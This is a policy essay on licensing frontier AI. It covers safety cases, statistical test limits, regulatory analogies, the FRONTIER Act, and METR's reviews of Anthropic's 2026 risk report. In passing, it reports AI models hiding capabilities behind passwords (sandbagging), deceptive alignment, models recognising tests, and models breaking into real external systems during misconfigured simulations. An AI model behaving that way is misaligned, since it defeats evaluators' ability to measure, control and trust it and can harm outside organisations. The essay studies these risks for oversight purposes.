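Mowshowitz compared published models with the release criteria in the Center for AI Policy's draft, such as plans for monitoring the model and shutting it down. He concluded that the models would fail most of the criteria, and that publishing a model in the draft's high-risk tier would logically have to be illegal. The draft avoids this conclusion by having officials weigh the risks against the benefits of open development rather than decide automatically. Mowshowitz seems right that the criteria and this exception are inconsistent, although people who doubt that these models are so dangerous would reject the criteria rather than the exception.

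### After release

*Certified Safe* doesn't require certificates to be renewed regularly, because better models soon replace old ones. Larkfield would instead repeat its tests with the agency from time to time, using the latest methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. It would also report harmful incidents and near misses, and let inspectors check that it still met the conditions of its certificate. If it didn't, the agency could fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate. A later section deals with emergency orders.

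Larkfield will also keep adjusting the model. *Certified Safe* would let it fix a safety problem while customers kept using the model, as long as it told the agency, which might then ask for some new tests. The Center for AI Policy's draft is stricter and requires a new permit for any substantial change to the model or its users. Mowshowitz wondered what would count as a new feature under the draft's similar rule for training permits. When he asked Google's Gemini to interpret that rule, it answered that a button for clearing the chat history might need a new permit, while an increase in the model's speed, which could matter far more for safety, might not.

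### Who should make the decision?

In the process described so far, a government agency makes most of the decisions. It sees applications from every developer, so it can use what it learns from one model when it examines the next. It can also keep secret tests. But it is hard to find staff who understand the models well enough and don't depend on the companies that make them. The Center for AI Policy's draft would let the agency pay up to 150% of normal government salaries in many posts. Its senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. Mowshowitz worried that these restrictions might be too harsh, and they would certainly exclude many of the people with recent experience of training such models.

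A government can instead license private verifiers and leave much of the examination to them, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark developed a broader version, in which companies must buy regulatory services from private regulators. Competition among them is supposed to make the regulators better at the job. *Certified Safe* doubts that it would, because a handful of developers with a few projects a year can hardly support a competitive market. Private firms also have little reason to share what they learn, and developers would have to trust them with valuable secrets. Letting a developer choose and pay its own verifier also creates a conflict of interest. Even so, *Certified Safe* sees no reason in principle why a private body couldn't hold the power to approve or refuse.

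The verifiers in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint could not block a model, so they would be closer to outside auditors. Their reports might still influence customers, insurers or a court.

Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, a developer refused a licence could appeal to a board, which could review the whole case again, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong approach, because criminal courts allow appeals to avoid punishing innocent people, whereas the worst mistake in licensing is to approve a dangerous model. If only the developer can appeal, repeated reviews will mostly turn refusals into approvals. Jules Robins, another reader of the draft, pointed out that it partly addresses this problem by giving a second senior official legal standing to challenge the head of the agency for not being cautious enough.

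### Medicines

Many supporters of licensing say they want "an FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA's system, at its core, combines compulsory testing with a veto. The regulator tells a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. Each power strengthens the other, because a company that needs approval has good reason to test as the regulator wants. The trials cost companies much more than the decision.

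This works for medicines under certain conditions. The regulator knows exactly which molecule it is approving and which company is responsible for it. That company would find it hard to run trials or sell the drug in secret. Officials also know most of the harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and can estimate how likely it is. Trials usually include enough patients to make such statistics meaningful.

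Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. There are few developers, everyone knows who they are, and their largest training runs are hard to hide. But Carpenter and Ezell identify four areas where the medicines model fits badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** Developers keep changing their models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan also noted, and customers connect them to other software.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a new model or give each possibility a reliable probability.
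- **The risks may spread.** A drug's side effects mostly stop with the patient, while a model could harm people who have never used it.
- **Several companies share the work.** One may own the data centre, another may train the model and a third may adapt it for customers.

The uncertainty about harms seems the most serious of these problems. Lawmakers could define a product as one version of a model and make each company responsible for its own part of the work, even if the boundaries were sometimes awkward, but no definition can provide the missing evidence about rare disasters. *Certified Safe*, citing Carpenter and Ezell, also warns of the "Lucretius problem", in which officials set standards as if no future harm could be much worse than past ones.

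Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the FDA too simply, but they don't conclude that governments should abandon the idea. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. This favours an approach like Belfield's, in which the government first collects notices and test results and later takes on a veto.

*Certified Safe* argues that AI developers, like drug companies, would want to keep a good reputation with their regulator. A drug company makes more money from its newest products than from its old ones, so it will soon need approval again. The paper expects the same of AI developers, because rivals overtake each model so quickly. That incentive is worth keeping, but a company whose model will be out of date within a year also loses more from each month of honest testing.

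### Aircraft

*Certified Safe* prefers the FAA as its main model, partly because of its record. It reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But that figure excludes foreign airlines. Two Boeing 737 MAXs, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA delegates part of aircraft certification to some of the manufacturer's own employees, who check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. They know the aircraft better than officials do, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement on crew alerts, and later hid what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a charge of conspiracy to defraud.

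An AI authority would also be tempted to delegate, probably more strongly, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. *Certified Safe* borrows a safeguard from the FAA, whose own pilots fly new aircraft, and would have the authority repeat some of the work independently. With AI, the authority must also make sure that its tests reveal what the model can do. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. Larkfield could submit a model that looked harmless in every test and give the password to its customers.

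### Nuclear reactors

A company that wants to build or run a nuclear power plant has to submit a safety case, and Belfield suggests the same for large training runs. He finds the comparison appealing because both industries depend on huge, expensive sites and on equipment from very few suppliers. The comparison is less helpful once training has finished, because a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a disk and taken elsewhere.

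Nuclear licensing is also slow. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. Critics say this kind of regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States, although *Certified Safe* notes that it is unclear how much of the industry's decline is due to regulation and how much to the general stagnation of electricity generation.

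Regulators can become faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it was approving many more. *Certified Safe* expects AI reviews to speed up in a similar way as officials build up standard tests and guidance. But the paper assumed in 2024 that each developer would produce a new generation of models only every one or two years. Anthropic alone released several models in 2026, and at that pace an 11-month review would leave many of them out of date before they went on sale.

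## What would a developer have to prove?

Before an authority can decide on Larkfield's new model, the law has to specify what the company must prove. It could require proof that Larkfield followed its own safety framework, that the framework is adequate, or that the model is safe enough. A safety framework is only a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them, so the company can follow it and still release a dangerous model.

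### Compliance, adequacy and safety

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires a trial in which 20 people with no training in biology use the model to attempt a harmless task that stands in for growing a dangerous virus. Larkfield treats the model as dangerous only if more than half of them succeed. Seven succeed, and a senior committee reviews the result, records its reasons and approves the release.

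Larkfield has complied with its framework, and an auditor who checked every record would confirm it. But the framework is inadequate, because a model that lets a third of beginners do this is dangerous on any sensible definition. The model isn't safe enough either. Thousands of customers could ask it for the same help, and Larkfield has added no safeguards because its framework didn't require any.

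An adequate framework doesn't guarantee a safe model, because even strict limits and good tests can miss an ability that nobody thought of. A company with a careless framework may release a model that is harmless only because it can't do very much.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a yearly compliance audit of every large frontier developer. The auditor would report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any departures from it, and assess the company's internal controls. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor wouldn't have to assess whether the framework is any good. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out a threshold like Larkfield's, but the bill itself requires only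 that a framework identify thresholds and doesn't specify where they should be.

Lawmakers could write specific tests and limits into the rules, or state a general principle, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, and let each developer show how it complies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking.

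Their recommendation assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That seems right for Larkfield's threshold, which an official could reject without knowing exactly what the figure should be. It is less convincing in harder cases, because an official needs expertise and access to information to judge a developer's evidence, and Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited amounts of both.

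### Affirmative safety

Some proposals would make the developer prove that its activities are safe enough, whatever its framework requires, which supporters call affirmative safety. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a compute threshold unless the developer has proved this. It criticises company policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities because they let a developer continue until a test finds one.

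A policy of that kind lets Larkfield continue when a test finds no danger, but under affirmative safety that result helps Larkfield only if it can also show that the test would have detected the danger if it were there.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) develops the idea into a system in which the regulator sets limits for certain risks and the developer presents evidence that it stays below them. This includes technical evidence about the model and operational evidence about the company, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. The operational evidence matters because Larkfield could build a well-protected model and then fail to act when customers reported a problem.

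*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the burden on developers, but points out that governments would need their own experts to check developers' claims. It expresses hope that developers would release models in phases and compete to produce the best evidence because customers want safe products. Competition might help with faults that customers notice, but it probably does less for catastrophic risk, since most victims of a biological attack would not be Larkfield's customers.

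### How a safety case works

The usual way to present such proof is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They predate frontier AI, and *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six industries in the United Kingdom use them.

A safety case starts with a top claim, which should be specific enough for someone to show that it is false. Larkfield's might be:

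*If we offer this version of the model to customers over the internet for the next year, the chance that it contributes to a biological attack with more than 50 deaths is below 1 in 10,000.*

The company then divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and states what it has assumed.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| We know the serious ways in which the model could contribute to an attack. | A list of hazards that outside biologists have reviewed | Attackers won't find a route that the biologists missed. |
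| Our safeguards stop customers from getting dangerous help. | Reports from specialists who tried to get round them | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the specialists. |
| Nobody will steal the weights. | Security inspections and simulated break-ins | Real thieves are no more capable than the simulated ones. |
| If any of this changes, we will notice and withdraw the model in time. | Monitoring records and emergency exercises | An attacker needs longer to do harm than we need to respond. |

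A reviewer can challenge the evidence or the assumptions, and should also ask whether the sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. Larkfield's sub-claims aren't enough, because nothing in its case deals with customers adapting the model through extra training, which many developers allow and which might remove the model's safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes sample wording that addresses this risk, with one claim that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities and another that nobody will steal its weights.

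Engineers in safety-critical industries commonly list the hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found that an argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, instead focused on whether the model was able to scheme. The complete example, for a company called RobotCorp, compensated by working through the separate routes to harm and adding controls.

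The words "in a given context" limit what a case can prove. Larkfield's case covers one version of the model, offered over the internet for a year. It doesn't cover publishing the weights or using the model inside the company without the customer safeguards. A hospital that builds the model into its own software would need a separate case for that software, with Larkfield's as one component. Engineers already combine cases this way, and doing so would help with the problem Carpenter and Ezell raised about several companies sharing the work.

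### "The model can't do it"

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. An early version of California's SB 1047 relied on this argument. *Safety Cases* quotes the bill as calling for a "positive safety determination" from developers that "excludes hazardous capabilities". A developer whose model had such capabilities could not have satisfied that wording by pointing to good safeguards.

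To prove that its model can't give dangerous help, Larkfield must have testers try seriously to bring out the ability, for example by giving the model useful tools, more time to think and extra training on the subject. It isn't enough for staff to ask for dangerous help and not get any. If the testers use weaker methods than an attacker would, the result shows only what the model does when people don't try very hard. The model should also fail by a comfortable margin, since people will find better methods after its release.

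*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives a demanding sample claim, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The same example also includes a different claim, that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to explain it, and someone who obtains the weights may be able to train the refusal away. Developers should therefore count refusals as a safeguard rather than as evidence that a system is incapable of harm.

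If Larkfield can prove the strong version for a particular danger, it doesn't need safeguards against that danger, and theft of the model wouldn't add to it. This becomes harder to prove as models improve, and Larkfield can't prove it here because seven of the 20 beginners succeeded.

### "The safeguards would stop it"

Larkfield can instead admit that its model has the ability and argue that its safeguards would prevent harm. It then has to show that the safeguards cover every way of reaching the model, that they work against determined attackers, and that they will keep working after an update. Testers should include outsiders with no stake in the release, and should have enough time to learn from failed attempts as an attacker would.

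Most of this evidence becomes worthless if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without Larkfield's filters or monitoring. As part of the safety case, Larkfield would therefore need to show where every copy of the weights is, who can reach it, whether one disloyal employee could take it and how quickly the company would notice. It would also have to say which attackers it expects to keep out. If a hired team spends three weeks trying to break in and fails, that is useful evidence that Larkfield can keep out ordinary criminals, but weak evidence that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service that can spend two years trying.

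The weights also need protection for as long as they are dangerous, which may be long after Larkfield stops selling the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to cover the security of unpublished weights. It would also treat unauthorised access to them as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report even if no harm has followed.

A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on this argument for any danger that its own filters or monitoring are meant to prevent. It would have to show that the model can't cause the harm, even after modification, or that the harm would be acceptable.

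Safeguards can also protect against the model itself, for example by limiting what it can do without a person's approval. For these safeguards, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* supports the cautious assumption, from earlier work by Balesni and colleagues, that the model is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer doesn't want. The developer must then show that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. This assumption probably makes the case harder to prove than necessary for many models, but it avoids relying on good intentions that nobody can yet confirm.

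### "The model can be trusted"

A developer might argue that its model would not cause a catastrophe even if it had the opportunity. This is called an alignment argument. It would be very valuable if the model were capable enough to get round its safeguards, but it is the hardest kind of argument to support.

The main difficulty is that a model may behave well in a test either because it has the aims its developer intended or because it has learned that good behaviour gets it through testing. Researchers call the second possibility deceptive alignment. Larkfield would need evidence that distinguishes the two, for example from a reliable way to examine the model's internal workings, or from tests that the model could not tell apart from real use.

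*Clear, Compelling Arguments* tries to put alignment cases on a firmer basis with methods from older safety-critical industries. Its worked example combines deceptive alignment with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The combination is sensible, because showing that a model is trustworthy would not rule out misuse. An attacker could still get the model's help by posing as a vaccine researcher, and a thief could retrain it.

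In 2024, Balesni and colleagues declined to base their case on alignment. Their reason for caution still applies to any developer that can't tell a trustworthy model from one that is pretending to be. Until someone solves this problem, a developer can use evidence of alignment as extra support but should not let the whole case depend on it.

### How much risk is acceptable?

No safety case can show that the risk is zero, so the law also needs a standard for acceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must mitigate risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. *Affirmative safety* and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* instead propose a limit on the risk itself.

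If Larkfield's model had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, it would cause an average of 10 deaths a year (0.001 × 10,000). If the model also sped up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year, Larkfield would easily pass the FRONTIER Act's test on that benefit alone.

Suppose the regulator sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of a disaster that size. Larkfield's risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the ceiling, and the 200 lives make no difference. This ceiling is only an illustration, and a regulator might choose a very different one.

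The argument for weighing benefits is that a ceiling on risk could keep a life-saving model off the market, and the deaths it would have prevented matter as much as deaths in a disaster. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that a 0.1% chance each year of losing 10,000 people at once may be worse than losing 10 every year, because such a disaster could overwhelm hospitals or start a war. The people at risk may also get few of the benefits and have no say in the decision.

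A ceiling on probability alone can also be too lenient. A model with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing a million people would pass Larkfield's ceiling, although it would cause 50 deaths a year on average. If it saved only five lives a year, it would fail the FRONTIER Act's test. The permitted probability therefore has to fall as the possible harm grows. A regulator would also have to consider how many models it approves, since ten models, each with an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, create a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

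The bill doesn't define which benefits count when a developer weighs them. If competing models would save 195 of the 200 people Larkfield's model would save, releasing it saves only five more, which is fewer than the 10 expected deaths. The bill is more precise about risk. A developer may ignore the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model. Larkfield therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

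Both standards depend on an estimate of the yearly risk, which may be the least reliable number in the calculation. If an outside expert puts the risk at 3% rather than 0.1%, expected deaths rise from 10 to 300 and Larkfield fails the benefit test as well.

Nuclear regulators have more experience with such figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy sets a goal that a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that people in the area face from all other causes. *Taking control* misstates this goal for the size of the extra risk as a requirement that a reactor have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. A regulator can use a goal like this because engineers have detailed models of how reactors fail and how radiation affects people. AI developers have no comparable models for a biological attack or a loss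 of control.

### Who does the weighing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act would let AI companies do their own cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a high-risk model. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the companies have a strong incentive to release such a model. He credited the bill with allowing the government to halt a deployment.

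The objection is right about who makes the decision, but it leaves out much of what the independent verifiers would do. They would assess whether a very large frontier developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that they would judge this by the benefit-risk standard. They would also assess the developer's internal use of its models. Larkfield would need both a verifier and an auditor because its new model puts it in the top tier.

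The bill sets these deadlines:

| Event | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Routine assessment | The verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. | At least every 6 months |
| Developer's reply | The developer tells the verifier how it is responding to the recommendations. | 14 days after receiving the report |
| Verifier's opinion | The verifier says whether that response is adequate. | 7 days after the reply |
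| Follow-up | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report. | 30 days after receiving the report |
| An earlier favourable finding no longer holds | The verifier sends a supplemental report. | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| The model falls short of the standard and poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce. | 72 hours |
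| Critical safety incident | The developer reports it to the Under Secretary. | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer tells a law enforcement agency. | 24 hours after discovery |
| Internal use | A large developer sends a summary of the catastrophic risks. | Every 3 months, unless officials agree to another schedule |

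The verifier's report goes to the government and to Larkfield on the same day, so the company can't hold back bad news. The verifier also has a reason to write down its doubts, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Larkfield doesn't have to wait for a report before it releases a model. If the verifier concludes that the model's risks outweigh its benefits, but doesn't find that a catastrophe is imminent, Larkfield must reply within 14 days. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it misses the deadline, refuses access to its records or misrepresents the facts, but the bill lists no penalty for keeping the model on sale against the verifier's advice. Regulations might add one, because the Under Secretary must write provisions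 on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". However, that phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers, so it may not apply to developers.

ARI's objection therefore holds for any danger short of an emergency. Even Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and helped develop the idea of independent verification, asked for more government tools to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The objection is stronger for developers below the top tier, because they need no verifier.

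The assessments would also start slowly. The government has 180 days to write the rules. Once it licenses the first suitable verifier, a very large developer has up to a year to retain one, and the first routine report could take another six months. Even if the government licensed a verifier on the day the rules appeared, Larkfield might not receive a report until two years after the bill became law.

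ARI wants a stricter rule. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The MONITOR Act's licensing requirement may be an exception. ARI says the government should set and enforce the standards, and should also check compliance at first because there is no private market for that yet.

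The FRONTIER Act may change too. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The other sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

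### What can a clean test result prove?

Suppose Larkfield sends its model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate might be zero, but even if it were 1 in 1,000, a test this small would probably show no failures.

The rule of three estimates how high the failure rate could be after a test with no failures. If each request has a probability *p* of producing a failure, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time.

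For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100. The number of trials rises quickly for rarer failures:

| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

If one trial failed, the bound would be about 4.7/*n*, so Larkfield would need roughly 470,000 trials instead of 300,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

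Even that rate may not be low enough. Larkfield's top claim was about the chance of an attack in a year. If 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and any one success could lead to an attack, a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 requires a failure rate below about 1 in 10 million for each attempt. Showing this takes 30 million trials without a failure. A computer might run that many written requests, but nobody could run a laboratory trial with 30 million beginners. If Larkfield had tested 30 beginners and none had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 10%.

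The rule of three also works only if the trials are independent and represent real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Larkfield's staff might produce 300,000 requests by rewording each of 300 basic ideas 1,000 times. If the model responds to every version of an idea the same way, the company has effectively run only 300 trials. It has shown a failure rate below 1 in 100, although it may report one below 1 in 100,000.

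Real attackers also look for weaknesses rather than choosing their requests at random, and when one finds a method that works, others can copy it. A trick that none of the 300,000 test requests used could still succeed almost every time. Customers and tools also change after release, so a test in March may not represent use in September.

The model may behave differently in testing than in real use. Larkfield could test one of the password-locked models from the previous section 300 million times without the password and learn nothing about how it behaves when given the password. A model that can recognise a test creates a similar problem, though nobody planned it, because its behaviour in tests is no longer a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

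A developer can reduce the number of trials by using several safeguards. If three safeguards each fail less than once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, all three should fail together less than once in a million. Larkfield could support the individual figures with about 900 clean trials instead of three million. But someone who steals the weights escapes both the filters and the monitoring, and a disguised request that fools the model may also fool a filter built from the same model. Testing each safeguard separately can't rule out these shared failures. Larkfield would have to test the safeguards together, or explain convincingly why a method that defeats one would not defeat the others.

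## Can any developer prove it today?

One of the fullest attempts so far is a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. One chapter argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that chapter in October and thought the conclusion was probably right, but found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment.

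### Anthropic's case and METR's review

The chapter in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its eight main claims use all three kinds of argument from the previous section:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm in secret (claim 1).
- Known misalignment should cause little harm, and Anthropic is unlikely to have missed a severe kind that would cause much more (claims 2 to 4).
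- Safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned after all (claims 5 and 6).
- Anthropic has considered the right threats, and there is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned (claims 7 and 8).

Anthropic thought its safeguards were "likely" to mitigate a catastrophe from misalignment it knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model were broadly misaligned without anyone realising, which is when the safeguards would matter most.

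In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

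These judgements are compatible. A best guess can rest on the balance of the evidence, but ruling out misalignment requires tests that would have given different results if the models had been misaligned. METR's agreement is weak evidence about Anthropic's next models because it rests mostly on the argument that the models can't do it, and that argument gets weaker as models improve.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

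Anthropic's disclosures also cast doubt on its monitoring. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company found an eleven-month gap in the automatic classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed some relevant records. Staff found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of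 about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Outside review helped here before the reviewers had read anything, because preparing for it led the company to recheck its work.

Models also often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results weaker evidence. OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

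In November, METR reviewed another chapter, about the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

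The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If a licence required the factor to stay below two, the licensing decision would depend on a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

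### What outside evaluators can see

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic as the first step in his plan for slowing AI development. The company announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors.

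Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The arrangement gives METR more freedom to publish than it had for its two autumn studies:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
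|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment chapter, October | The internal version of the report | It could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing. |
| Assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, November | Data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff | It could redact anything that wasn't public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. |
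| Embedded team, since October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | It can't veto findings. It can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can object in public. |

The November study shows how much redactions can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Some redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. By contrast, redactions generally removed nothing important to the conclusions of a pilot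 study early in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it doesn't apply to showing the evidence to a licensing authority that can keep it from competitors.

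The embedded team still depends on Anthropic. The company chose METR and decides what METR's staff may see. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

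Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

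An authority could instead judge developers by their safety frameworks, which many have already published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

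A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, including how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

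Most companies scored close to zero for finding previously unidentified dangers. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and the frameworks often used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. An auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Such wording weakens any law that mainly checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would.

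The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Some scores are probably out of date, since companies revise their frameworks. The main gaps still matter for licensing, because an authority can't approve a level of risk that the applicant hasn't defined.

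### Can experts recognise good safety work?

Even with full access and clear documents, officials would still have to judge whether a developer's methods were any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a related skill by asking experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. To estimate agreement, the study compared the preferences of one pair of researchers with the scores of the other pair; chance agreement would be about 50%.

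| Comparisons included | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where researchers felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

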